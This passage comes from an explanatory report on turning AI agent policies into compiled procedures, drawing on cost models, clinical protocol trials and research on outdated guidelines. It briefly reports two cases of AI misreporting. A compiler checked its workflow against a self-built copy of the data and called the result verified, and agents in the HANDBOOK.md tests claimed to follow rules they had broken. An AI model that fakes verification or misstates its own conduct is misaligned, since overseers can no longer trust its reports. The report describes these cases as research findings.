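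These requests involved new accounts, songs and dates, but every instruction had also appeared in the traces. With only one trace, the compiler treated the details of that case as part of the procedure, and success fell to 4 out of 10 on alarms and 2 out of 10 on songs. Three traces were enough to restore it to 10 out of 10 on both.

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in programs written from a single run. Programs written from a run and the general form of the request solved all 108 unseen versions of a set of data-analysis tasks. On the original 120 tasks, they used about one-seventieth as many input tokens as an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers don't report the cost of writing the programs.

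They also gave Haiku written skills based on its past runs. In one run, the agent had answered a question about percentage growth by comparing two totals, and happened to be right. The resulting skill, which kept this shortcut, lowered accuracy on that type of request from 87% to 67%.

### Costs missing from the break-even counts

Some attempts to compile a task into a program fail, and a business has to pay for those too. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, studied agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, for example to add a contact on a phone. They made 20 attempts to compile such tasks, using GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, and 11 succeeded. Each working program recovered the cost of making it within 2 to 16 uses. But DeepSeek's failed attempts used a median of 1.7 million tokens, 6.6 times as many as its successful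 ones.

To allow for failures, the researchers add (1/p − 1) × C_fail to the cost of a successful attempt, where p is the chance of success and C_fail is the cost of a failure. With DeepSeek's ratio of failure cost to success cost, if half of all attempts failed, each working program would cost 7.6 times as much as the successful attempt alone, and a break-even point of 5 uses would become 38. This calculation assumes that repeated attempts eventually work, but none of the three models managed to compile the task of saving a marker on a map.

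None of these counts includes staff time, which is a much larger omission. If someone earning a hypothetical $60 an hour spends one hour reviewing the artist workflow, its break-even point rises from 50 runs to about 27,000, because each run saves less than a quarter of a cent. Someone also has to prepare the correct answers for Trooskens and colleagues' accuracy check, and the compiler that works from traces needs a safe copy of the system for trial runs.

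Skipping the review would be risky. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler built its own copy of the artist data, ran its workflow on that copy and reported the result as verified. The researchers had to add a rule that workflows must read from the real system.

The counts also leave out M, the cost of upkeep. Ming and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that a change to a screen can stop a program from working. Trooskens and colleagues warn that a new model may require repeating the validation. The longer a procedure lasts, the more times it can be used to recover its cost.

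Rare cases hardly affect an average and are easy to overlook, so the shop could work out the break-even point for each branch separately. If a branch for faulty kettles costs $200 to write and test, and each use saves an $8 referral to staff, it pays for itself after 25 faulty kettles. A shop that sees three a year should probably leave those cases to staff. It would still need to add an edge that refers these customers to staff, because the current graph leads to a refusal.

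Finally, the formula requires a forecast of N. García-Carrasco and colleagues could generate only 24 to 27 distinct versions of each task, fewer than the number needed to break even. Ming and colleagues simulated the problem using the order of events in hospital, purchasing and Wikipedia records. In all twelve combinations of model and record, compiling each task at the first opportunity cost more than never compiling. Waiting until past demand suggested enough future use cost 17.3% less on average than never compiling. A new refund desk could likewise start with the policy, count each type of case for a few months, and write procedures for the common ones.

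### Falling model prices

Cheaper models reduce the saving from each use of a procedure. If the cost per case fell to a tenth for both methods in the first refund example, the shop would need about 131,600 cases to break even instead of 13,160, because the $5,000 for writing and upkeep is mostly wages, which don't fall with token prices. A model can draft the procedure more cheaply, but someone still has to review it. When the only costs are tokens, as in Trooskens and colleagues' 17 requests, a price cut reduces the cost of creating the procedure and the saving per use by the same proportion, so the break-even count stays the same.

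*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. List prices fall less evenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, while the prices of leading models show almost no steady decline. Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.8 the same as its predecessor, but later set the price of Opus 5.5 20% below that of Opus 5.

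Agents may also use more tokens as prices fall. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot, and expects providers to keep some of the savings from cheaper computing. If a shop moves to a stronger model or lets its agent reason for longer, c_r could stay almost the same.

The shop should therefore estimate c_r over the procedure's whole life. If the shop handled its 13,160 cases evenly over a year in which its model's price halved, it would save only about $3,600 of the $5,000 it needed.

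How much compiled programs save depends heavily on token prices. Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million requests a month would cost $22,000 by asking the model directly and $555 with compiled programs, a ratio of 40 to 1. They assume prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, asking the model directly would cost about $6,200 for the same number of tokens, including infrastructure, and the ratio would be 12 to 1. Compiled programs would still save over $5,000 a month, but few shops handle that many requests.

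Cheaper tokens don't reduce what a wrong refusal costs the shop, so as token prices fall, the decision comes to depend mostly on error rates. If running costs were a tenth of the original figures and mistakes still cost $20 each, the procedure would never pay for itself if its error rate were more than about 0.2 percentage points higher than the policy's. If its error rate were two percentage points lower than the policy's, it would break even after about 11,400 cases, and nearly all of the saving would come from avoided mistakes.

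## What trials of clinical protocols and checklists found

Hospitals have been testing written procedures against expert judgement for decades. Clinicians in one group follow set rules, those in another decide for themselves, and researchers count deaths, complications or days on a ventilator. Researchers can therefore find that patients did no better even though staff followed the rules faithfully. Most tests of AI agents have no separate measure of outcomes, because they grade the agent on what the policy requires.

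The trials cover checklists and protocols. A checklist reminds experts of what they already know to do and leaves the decisions to them. A protocol contains rules that determine the next step. At the refund desk, a checklist might remind the agent, just before it pays, to make sure it has looked at the courier's record and confirmed the amount. The manager's six steps are a protocol. A checklist trial mostly tests whether experts forget things, while a protocol trial tests whether following the rules leads to decisions as good as the experts' own. Many hospital protocols set rules for some steps and leave others to the doctor's judgement.

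### Taking patients off a ventilator

A mechanical ventilator breathes for patients who can't do so themselves, and doctors call the process of taking them off it weaning. Each extra day raises the risk of lung infections and blood clots, but if staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back. Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, used a protocol that resembles a small workflow graph:

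1. Each day, a nurse or respiratory therapist checks the patient against ten reasons not to proceed, such as low blood oxygen or the lack of a cough reflex. One of the ten is that a doctor has forbidden the check.
2. If none applies, staff divide the patient's breathing rate by the volume of each breath. Fast, shallow breathing gives a high number, and the patient goes on only if it is 105 or less.
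3. The patient breathes for an hour with little or no help from the machine. Staff stop the trial if there are signs of trouble, such as chest pain or marked distress, and try again the next morning.
4. Staff tell the doctor the result, and the doctor decides whether to remove the tube.

An earlier trial had shown that a similar protocol could work. In *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously* (Ely, Baker and colleagues, 1996), staff screened 300 patients every day. In one group, patients who met the criteria then had a two-hour breathing trial, and their doctors were told if they passed. According to Rubenfeld, in *Weaning physicians from weaning*, an investigator told the doctor in person that the patient had an 85% chance of staying off the ventilator for 48 hours. The other group had only the daily screening. Doctors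 made all the clinical decisions in both groups.

The patients whose doctors were told spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 days for the others, and 20% had complications, compared with 41%. Most of the time saved came after patients met the screening criteria. From then, the first group waited a median of one day to come off the ventilator and the second group waited three. The protocol therefore seems to have worked mainly by testing patients promptly and giving doctors the result, which is closer to a reminder than to rules that replace their judgement. It did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care or in hospital.

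Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues (1997), in *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*, had nurses and respiratory therapists wean 179 patients under a protocol, while doctors directed weaning for another 178. The protocol patients came off the ventilator sooner, and about as many patients died in each group. The evidence for the difference in weaning time was fairly weak, since it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on one standard test and just past it on another.

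Krishnan and colleagues then tried their protocol in a medical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins, where they expected less room for improvement. Twelve doctors covered its 14 beds. They spent about three hours a day on rounds, using a printed template covering each body system. The researchers assigned 154 patients to the protocol and 145 to usual care, based on whether each patient's hospital number was odd or even.

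| Trial | Patients | Doctor-hours per bed per day | Median time on ventilator, protocol | Median time on ventilator, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ely and colleagues, 1996 | 300 | 3.5 | 4.5 days | 6 days |
| Kollef and colleagues, 1997 | 357 | 4.0 | 35 hours | 44 hours |
| Krishnan and colleagues, 2004 | 299 | 9.5 | 60.4 hours | 68.0 hours |

The 2004 difference could easily have been due to chance, and the protocol made no significant difference to deaths or to how often patients had to go back on the ventilator. Staff did the daily check on 86% of the days it was due and ran the breathing trial 88% of the times a patient qualified for it, so poor adherence doesn't explain the result.

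Krishnan and colleagues think the explanation is how much attention doctors could give stable patients. Unstable patients take up doctors' time, so a stable patient who only needs to come off the ventilator tends to wait. A protocol shortens that wait in a thinly staffed unit, but this unit had two to three times as many doctor-hours per bed as the units in the earlier trials. The printed template may also have prompted doctors to think about the ventilator every day. The researchers present both explanations as speculation, since they reached them after the trial by comparing hospitals that differed in many other ways.

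The trial also had limited power to detect a modest benefit. Krishnan and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of one day, and the gap they observed, 7.6 hours, was not much smaller than the nine hours in Kollef and colleagues' trial. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated a reduction of under an hour. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit in a unit like this one, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

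Staff can slow a protocol down. Patients in the protocol group spent a median of 3 hours in their final breathing trial, compared with 1.6 hours under usual care, although one hour was enough to pass. Nurses were reluctant to interrupt the doctors' rounds to report that a patient had passed, and doctors who were interrupted often put off the decision until they reached that patient.

### The argument over the 2004 trial

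In an editorial published with the trial, the journal's editor, Martin Tobin, concluded that an intelligent doctor who adapts the lessons of protocol research to each patient should do better than "the inflexible application of that protocol". Morris (2004), in *Clinical trial of a weaning protocol*, objected that the data didn't support this. The two groups had done equally well, which is not evidence that doctors do better without a protocol. The trial also hadn't tested inflexible application, because doctors could remove a protocol patient's tube on their own judgement, and they withdrew ten patients from the protocol.

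Morris also doubted that care differed enough between the two groups. The doctors also trained at another hospital that already used the protocol, the unit's staff had spent two months learning it, and doctors in the usual-care group were free to order the same tests. If those doctors had absorbed the protocol's principles, the trial compared the protocol with care that already partly followed it. Krishnan and colleagues reviewed 50 usual-care records and found that doctors had weaned patients in several ways, so they weren't simply copying the protocol's steps. They may still have learned to check earlier whether patients were ready.

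The dispute later extended to the 1996 trial. Tobin wrote that doctors had weaned 76% of its usual-care patients, and none of its protocol patients, with a setting in which the machine delivers a fixed number of breaths. If that were right, the protocol might have done better only because usual care used a worse technique. Ely (2007), in *Comment on "Remembrance of weaning past"*, replied that Tobin's claim was a factual error. Either way, any comparison with usual care depends on what usual care was, and trial reports often include little detail about it.

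### What the reviews of weaning add

*The usefulness of weaning protocols*, a 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 17 trials with 2,434 patients. Protocols shortened the time on a ventilator by an average of 26%, with a plausible range of 13% to 37%. Results varied widely between trials, and neither the type of unit nor the type of protocol explained why. Patients in neurosurgical units didn't benefit. Like Krishnan and colleagues, some of the researchers suspected that how the hospital was organised mattered, but too few trials had recorded this for Cochrane to check.

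More recent reviews have not settled the question. *Nurse-led weaning protocols* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that nurse-led protocols shortened time on the ventilator by an average of 1.78 days, but this was based on only five studies. Two were randomised trials, both at high risk of bias.

The details of a protocol can matter as much as having one. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* describes two trials of protocols that used a daily check followed by a breathing test. The protocol shortened ventilation by 1.2 days in one trial and made no difference in the other. In the trial that found no difference, staff turned the ventilator down to minimal settings before they checked whether the child was ready, and the reviewers think this order kept children on the ventilator longer.

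Ventilators that wean patients automatically are the closest medical parallel to an AI agent. Their software measures the patient's breathing and adjusts the support under fixed rules. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 trials of such systems with 5,052 patients. Automated weaning probably cut time on the ventilator by 24%, with little or no effect on deaths, and fewer patients needed the breathing tube put back. The comparison groups included both staff who followed written protocols and staff who used their own judgement, so part of the gain may come from software applying rules more promptly than people do.

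These ventilators are more like compiled code than a language model. They act on numbers they measure directly, much as the refund graph's third node compares two dates. Their task involves no judgments like whether a shop has treated someone fairly, and staff remain nearby if a patient has a problem the software can't measure.

### Septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes blood pressure to fall so far that the organs begin to fail. *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (Rivers and colleagues, 2001) tested a detailed protocol for the first six hours of treatment. Staff placed a catheter in a large vein near the heart and gave fluids until the pressure there reached a target. If the patient's blood pressure was still too low, they gave drugs to raise it. They also measured the oxygen left in the blood returning to the heart. If it was below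 70% of capacity, they gave a transfusion, and if that wasn't enough, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat.

The trial had 263 patients, all in one emergency department in Detroit. In the protocol group 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% under standard treatment. That is roughly one life saved for every six patients treated, a very large effect for a change in procedure. An international campaign to improve sepsis care adopted the approach in 2004.

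Three larger trials, with 4,183 patients in total, later tested it again: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. The first row of the table gives the original trial's deaths in hospital. The other rows use figures collected by Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues (2015) in *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*.

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with protocol | Deaths with usual care | Deaths counted |
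|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers and colleagues, 2001 | 1 | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS, 2014 | 31 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | Within 60 days |
| ARISE, 2014 | 51 | 1,591 | 18.6% | 18.8% | Within 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | 56 | 1,251 | 29.5% | 29.2% | Within 90 days |

None of the later differences was statistically significant. In a third ProCESS group, doctors followed a simpler protocol that didn't require continuous monitoring through a catheter, and 18.2% of patients died. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that adherence was above 88% in both ProCESS protocol groups, yet following the protocols made no measurable difference to survival.

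The full protocol still had drawbacks. Patients treated under it were about twice as likely to receive a blood transfusion as those given usual care, and in ProMISe they spent longer in intensive care.

### Why the sepsis protocol stopped helping

Gupta and colleagues argue that usual care had caught up with the protocol by the time of the later trials, because doctors recognised sepsis sooner and treated it faster. Patients in the usual-care groups received antibiotics and fluids before they entered the trials. In ARISE, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 70 minutes with the protocol and 67 without it.

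Mouncey and colleagues (2015), who ran ProMISe, describe hospitals' adoption of the protocol as limited. Doctors seem to have taken up early recognition, antibiotics and fluids, but often left out the catheter targets. The later trials therefore tested mainly the remaining parts, which apparently gave the average patient no added benefit.

The protocol's defenders reply that the later trials tested it on different patients. *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* (Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues, 2016), which Rivers co-wrote, compares the four trials in detail. At the start, the oxygen level in the blood returning to the heart averaged about 49% in Detroit and between 70% and 73% in the later trials. The protocol's target was 70%, so a typical patient in the later trials had already reached it, and the steps for raising the oxygen level would often have been unnecessary.

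Early treatment also differed between the trials. In the first six hours after arrival, the Detroit protocol group received about 5.0 litres of fluid and the comparison group 3.5 litres. In the later trials the usual-care patients received 4.0 to 4.4 litres, and the gap between the groups was much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the later trials excluded between 43% and 67% of eligible patients, compared with 10% in Detroit. In the original trial, unlike the later ones, the intensive care staff who took over didn't know which treatment a patient had received.

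Their broadest objection is that critics have reduced the protocol to the catheter and its targets, when it also included finding high-risk patients early and giving them the right antibiotics. By that definition, patients in every group of the later trials received a large part of the protocol.

Both sides accept that the Detroit hospital had a very high death rate before the trial, with more than half of such patients dying, and that early treatment had improved greatly by the time of the later trials. It is unclear whether the full protocol would still help a very sick patient who arrives untreated. ARISE found no benefit among its most severely ill patients, but there were only 69 of them.

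The original trial also cannot show which steps saved lives, because it tested them all at once. *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn't improve outcomes*, from Britain's health research funder, the NIHR, summarises a later analysis that pooled the three trials. The summary concludes that some parts of the protocol are probably beneficial, but that it is unclear which. Mansoor and colleagues report that sepsis care has since moved towards treatment tailored to the patient, while keeping the protocol's emphasis on speed.

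A business that compiles a policy into a graph could have the same problem. If results improve, the manager won't know whether the gain came from the order of the steps, one well-placed check, or an extra fact that someone looked up while writing the graph. The experiments with STAGE and PolicyGuide are more informative about this than the 2001 trial because they changed parts of the system separately.

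### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. It is meant to improve communication and catch omissions, and it doesn't tell the surgeon how to operate.

Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 studies of the WHO surgical checklist in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The five studies below are among those that compared deaths before and after hospitals introduced the checklist.

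| Study | Patients before | Patients after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO programme, 2009 | 3,733 | 3,955 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Switzerland, 2013 | 609 | 1,818 | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 109,341 | 106,370 | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Chile, 2016 | 29,250 | 29,250 | 0.82% | 0.65% |
| Auckland, 2021 | 9,475 | 10,589 | 4% | 3% |

In the WHO study that made the checklist famous, deaths fell by almost half, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients. When hospitals across Ontario adopted the checklist, complications fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the fall in deaths was so small that it could have been due to chance. The Ontario study was large enough that it would very likely have detected a halving of the death rate.

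Different starting points may explain part of this. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the WHO hospitals' rate after it, although the hospitals treated different mixes of patients. If Ontario's teams already did most of the steps on the checklist, introducing it would have changed little.

None of the studies in the table randomly assigned who would use the checklist, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the improvement. In Auckland, for example, patients' results improved throughout 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist arrived in 2007. The same caution applies to a 2019 study of hospital admissions in Scotland, which also found lower mortality with the checklist.

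Qaiser and colleagues conclude that the checklist reduces deaths, since 12 of the 13 studies reported a decrease. That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it includes the Ontario and Auckland studies, where the decrease wasn't statistically significant, and gives a study of a few hundred patients the same weight as one of 200,000.

### Whether teams used the checklist

Staff may not do what a checklist's items describe, even after their hospital introduces it. A nurse can tick the box for confirming the patient's identity without asking the patient. The Ontario comparison relied on the date each hospital adopted the checklist, so it is weak evidence of what happened in any particular operation.

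Only a few of the reviewed studies recorded how fully teams used the checklist, and their results differ widely. In a 2011 study at an Iranian hospital, teams complied completely with just five items, but the share of patients with complications still fell from 22.9% to 10%. In a 2012 study in Connecticut, trained observers found that teams completed 97% of the checklist's sections. Qaiser and colleagues also describe hospitals where some items are pointless because the equipment is missing; for example, a team can't check that a blood oxygen monitor works if it doesn't have one.

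The Connecticut study also separated the checklist from the training that came with it. Adverse events affected 23.6% of earlier patients, 15.9% of those whose team had only the training, and 8.2% of those whose team also used the checklist. Half of the total improvement came with training alone. The 8.2% figure comes from 73 operations, or about six patients with an adverse event, so the exact split is unreliable.

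Someone may also need to make sure that a checklist leads to action. *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration as potential factors* describes an intensive care unit where doctors in one group received prompts about checklist items. They needed a prompt to consider a breathing trial on 14% of patient-days. Ventilated patients in that group had a median of 22 ventilator-free days, compared with 16 in the control group. There were only 77 such patients, and the share who came off the ventilator at all did not differ significantly between the groups.

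### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson for agents is that a procedure's value depends on how well the executor does without it. The weaning protocol helped least where doctors had time to assess patients, and the sepsis protocol stopped helping once ordinary treatment had improved. Language models show a similar but less regular pattern, because some weak models can't carry out the steps they are given. A comparison using last year's model may therefore overstate how much a procedure will help this year's, just as the Detroit trial overstated how much its protocol would help in 2014.

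In the HANDBOOK.md tests, agents reported that they had followed rules they had broken, much as clinical staff can tick a box for a step they skipped. An agent's checklist is easier to enforce than a surgeon's, because software can block a payment until the log shows that the agent has opened the courier's record, although it can't confirm that the agent took proper account of the record's contents.

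Several of the reasons protocols help clinicians don't apply to agents. Doctors get tired, and an unstable patient draws their attention away from a stable one. An agent can handle each customer in a separate conversation, so a difficult case needn't delay an easy one. Agents' lapses have different causes, such as losing track of a rule in a long handbook, and a reminder that works on a busy doctor may not prevent them. The surgical checklist also helps by getting team members to talk to each other, which doesn't apply to an agent working alone.

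Professional status also matters in hospitals. A weaning protocol lets a nurse or therapist start a test without waiting for a doctor's order, and some of its benefit may come from that permission. A refund agent already has whatever authority the shop's software gives it. Unlike the nurses at Johns Hopkins, who hesitated to interrupt doctors on their rounds, the agent won't hesitate to interrupt a manager, but the manager may be just as slow to respond.

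Perhaps the most important difference is that clinicians can depart from a protocol, whereas a refund agent under a frozen graph can't override it. Doctors at Johns Hopkins could forbid the daily check, remove the tube early or withdraw a patient. These trials tested protocols with an expert standing by, so they can't show how well the same rules would work without one.

Agents are in some ways easier to study than clinicians. A doctor who has learned a protocol can't forget it when treating a patient in the usual-care group, which was one of Morris's worries about the 2004 trial. A developer can run the same model on the same case with and without the procedure, as often as the budget allows, without one run affecting the other.

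Such reruns still score the agent against someone's judgment of the right answer. To find out whether customers are better off, the shop could randomly assign real returns, as the hospitals did with their trials, to an agent with the procedure or an agent with the policy. It could then compare complaints and wrong decisions, with staff reviewing the cases without knowing which agent handled them. If the procedure cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, about 770 returns in each group would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a trial of that size might include only a handful of late parcels, so the shop would learn little about the cases in which the two agents differ most.

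## How and how fast procedures go out of date

A trial on real returns would show how well the refund procedure worked while the trial ran, but the shop would keep using it long afterwards, as its couriers, products and customers changed. A procedure is stale if it was right when written but has since become wrong. Practice drift is a separate problem, in which the text stays the same but people or agents gradually stop following it.

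### Four ways to become stale

A procedure can go out of date when a tool it uses changes. Node 4 of the refund graph compares the date a parcel arrived with the date the courier promised. If the courier starts overwriting the promised date whenever a parcel runs late, every parcel will appear to have arrived on time. The graph will then refuse customers it would previously have referred to staff. The courier's system will still return a date in the right format, so no error will appear. If the courier renamed the field instead, the lookup would fail and someone would probably notice that day.

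Jiang and colleagues point out that changes in tools and data formats can break a skill that nobody has edited, and that few systems check for such changes. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) likewise warns that a skill can become "operationally wrong" while its form remains valid.

The shop can also amend its policy and forget to update the procedure, as it did with the Christmas extension, which it never added to step 3. Even someone who looks for the changes may struggle to find them. *Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) studied nine revised guidelines from NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England and Wales. The revisions amended, deleted or replaced 296 recommendations, but recorded the change for only 167 of them and explained it for 81. A recent date on a guideline also didn't mean that all of its contents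 had been rechecked, because 62% of the recommendations in the revised guidelines were carried over without a new review of the evidence.

New evidence can show that a step was a mistake. The manager decided to take customers' word that their goods were unused, which was reasonable given what the shop knew. If the warehouse later finds limescale in one in five of the "unused" kettles, the shop should change node 5, even though its policy and tools haven't changed.

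Finally, the mix of cases can shift. Suppose the shop begins selling overseas, where delivery takes four weeks. The 30 days run from the order, so these customers have about two days to return a kettle that arrived on time. The procedure worked well for the customers the manager had in mind, but the shop now has others. Something similar may have happened to the sepsis protocol, which lost its advantage once hospitals were treating patients earlier anyway.

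### Drift in practice

In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people on board, although the crew of one radar plane was controlling both flights. Scott Snook, an army officer who investigated the accident in his book *Friendly Fire*, explained it partly by "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In his account, the people involved had behaved much as one would expect.

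Small departures from a procedure usually do no harm, so people have little reason to stop making them. They become more dangerous when someone else relies on the written procedure. For example, the shop's warehouse staff might be required to open every returned box, but in busy weeks they start accepting any box that looks sealed. After months without trouble, the manager, who thinks staff still open every box, lets the agent refund more expensive goods on the customer's word.

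People often use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for the same thing, but she studied a different kind of case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart in 1986 after the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, killing all seven crew members. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but the archives showed that NASA had a clear decision-making process and had followed it consistently.

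Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how people inside NASA came to accept repeated evidence that something was wrong. Each time the shuttle's seals showed signs of danger, NASA acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched again. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA judged each flight by the damage it had accepted on the last one. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She also blamed pressure to keep flying and the way the organisation kept information from those who needed it.

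Practice can therefore drift even when every decision is documented. The refund desk manager might approve the return of a kettle with an opened box, then one that the customer had rinsed, then one that had boiled water once, comparing each with the last approval rather than the policy. A shop that adds every ruling to its policy would have a complete record of the drift but might still not notice it.

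Code that compares two dates can't drift like this, but a model's behaviour can change overnight if the shop moves to a new version. On SOP-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Claude Opus 4 with the same procedures and agent design. The staff who work with the agent can drift too, including those who decide the cases it escalates.

### How long medical guidance lasts

Medicine has the best measurements of how long written guidance stays valid. Paul Shekelle led the best-known study, *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), which assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency. The researchers searched for new evidence and surveyed the experts who had helped write the guidelines. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could reach no conclusion about the last.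 They estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

According to the agency's summary, AHRQ (2002), a guideline fell into the worst category if new evidence cast doubt on at least one key recommendation or required a new recommendation. The guidelines on heart failure and depression were in this category, while both guidelines on pressure ulcers were still valid.

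Researchers in Spain later tracked 113 individual recommendations from four guidelines. They counted a recommendation as out of date from the day the first study that could trigger an update was published. By that measure, 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. Deciding which studies were important enough was difficult, and the clinical experts and the methodologist agreed poorly. The work took 43 people about 1,171 hours.

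NICE's ordinary guidelines had a median life of 60 months. Its COVID-19 guidance changed much faster. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations that NICE kept under continuous review, with weekly searches for new evidence. Their median life was 739 days, or about 24 months.

| Guidance | When researchers counted it as outdated | Still valid |
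|---|---|---|
| 17 US guidelines | New evidence and expert judgement called for an update | 90% at 3.6 years, 50% at 5.8 years |
| 113 Spanish recommendations | Someone published a study that could trigger an update | 92% at 1 year, 78% at 4 years |
| NICE guidelines | The guideline no longer reflected the evidence; NICE checked after 3 years | 86% at 3 years, 50% at 5 years |
| 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations | NICE published an update or withdrew the recommendation | 50% at 739 days |

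The COVID-19 figure measures when NICE acted, so it includes edits to wording and links as well as changes in the evidence. Half of the recommendations lasted at least 739 days, and a quarter ended between days 739 and 781. That suggests NICE withdrew or replaced many of them together after the emergency had eased, rather than one at a time as new research made them outdated.

A business may learn more from the differences between types of advice than from the overall median. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. The parts of a shop's procedure may also go out of date at different rates. The instruction to confirm an amount before paying might last for decades, while a step that relies on a courier's website might be out of date within a year.

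Guidance can also be out of date on the day it appears. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) examined 100 reviews of medical treatments. According to results quoted by the medical search service Trip Database (2007), important new evidence had appeared for 7% of the reviews by the time they were published, and for 23% within two years. The median time before such evidence appeared was 5.5 years.

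### When to review a procedure

The two US figures show how the risk changes as a guideline ages. If the risk were constant, the share of guidelines still valid after t years would be

S(t) = 0.5^(t / 5.8)

The share would then fall to 90% after 5.8 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.9 years. Shekelle's estimate was 3.6 years, so few guidelines expired early and many expired later. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out, allows for this:

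S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale and k, the shape, determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is greater. Fitting the curve to both US figures gives

k = ln(ln 2 / ln(1/0.9)) / ln(5.8/3.6) ≈ 3.95

and λ is about 6.4 years. The risk at any moment is proportional to t^(k−1), roughly the cube of the guideline's age. A valid guideline that is six years old is therefore nearly eight times as likely to expire in the next month as one that is three years old.

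| Age in years | Still valid if risk is constant | Still valid if risk rises (k = 3.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 79% | 99% |
| 3 | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | 62% | 85% |
| 5 | 55% | 68% |
| 6 | 49% | 45% |

Suppose a hospital wants no more than a 5% chance that a guideline has expired since its last check. With a constant risk, it would have to check every five months. With the rising risk, the first check could wait three years, but the second should follow about seven months later and the third about five months after that. In general, the nth check is due after 3 × n^(1/k) years.

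The study recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* (Martínez García, Arévalo-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2012) reports that most handbooks for guideline developers adopted that interval. On the fitted curve, three years is suitable for the first review but too long to wait for the second, because a guideline that passes at three years has a 52% chance of going out of date before it is six years old. A full rewrite using current evidence would presumably reset the guideline's age to zero, but a review that finds nothing to change would not.

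The curve is based on only 17 guidelines, all four to eight years old when the researchers assessed them. Both US figures have wide margins of error, but even the combination within those margins that flattens the curve most (2.6 and 6.6 years) gives a shape parameter of 2, so the risk of going out of date still rises with age. NICE's figures give a shape parameter of about 3, but NICE checked guidelines after three years, so some may have expired earlier without being noticed.

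The Spanish recommendations followed the opposite pattern, with the risk of expiring falling over time. Of the recommendations still valid at the start of each year, 8% expired in the first year, 7% in the second, 5% in the third and 4% in the fourth. The figures for systematic reviews are consistent with a nearly constant risk. The guidelines and the Spanish recommendations may differ because experts who judge a whole guideline tend to call it outdated only after several changes have built up, whereas the Spanish researchers counted a recommendation as expired from the first important study. The manager of a refund desk therefore can't assume that new procedures will stay valid for the first three years.

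Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, warned that reviewing guidelines on a fixed schedule wastes effort in a field that changes slowly and comes too late in one that changes fast. NICE later dropped its routine three-year review and began alternating quick and full checks every two years.

### Procedures that rest on many assumptions

A procedure for an agent also depends on technical details that don't affect a medical guideline. The refund graph will go wrong for some customers if the order database's field names change, the courier's dates change meaning or the payment tool requires a different request.

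If a procedure rests on n independent assumptions, and each has a probability q of failing in a year, the chance that all of them still hold after t years is

S(t) = (1 − q)^(n × t)

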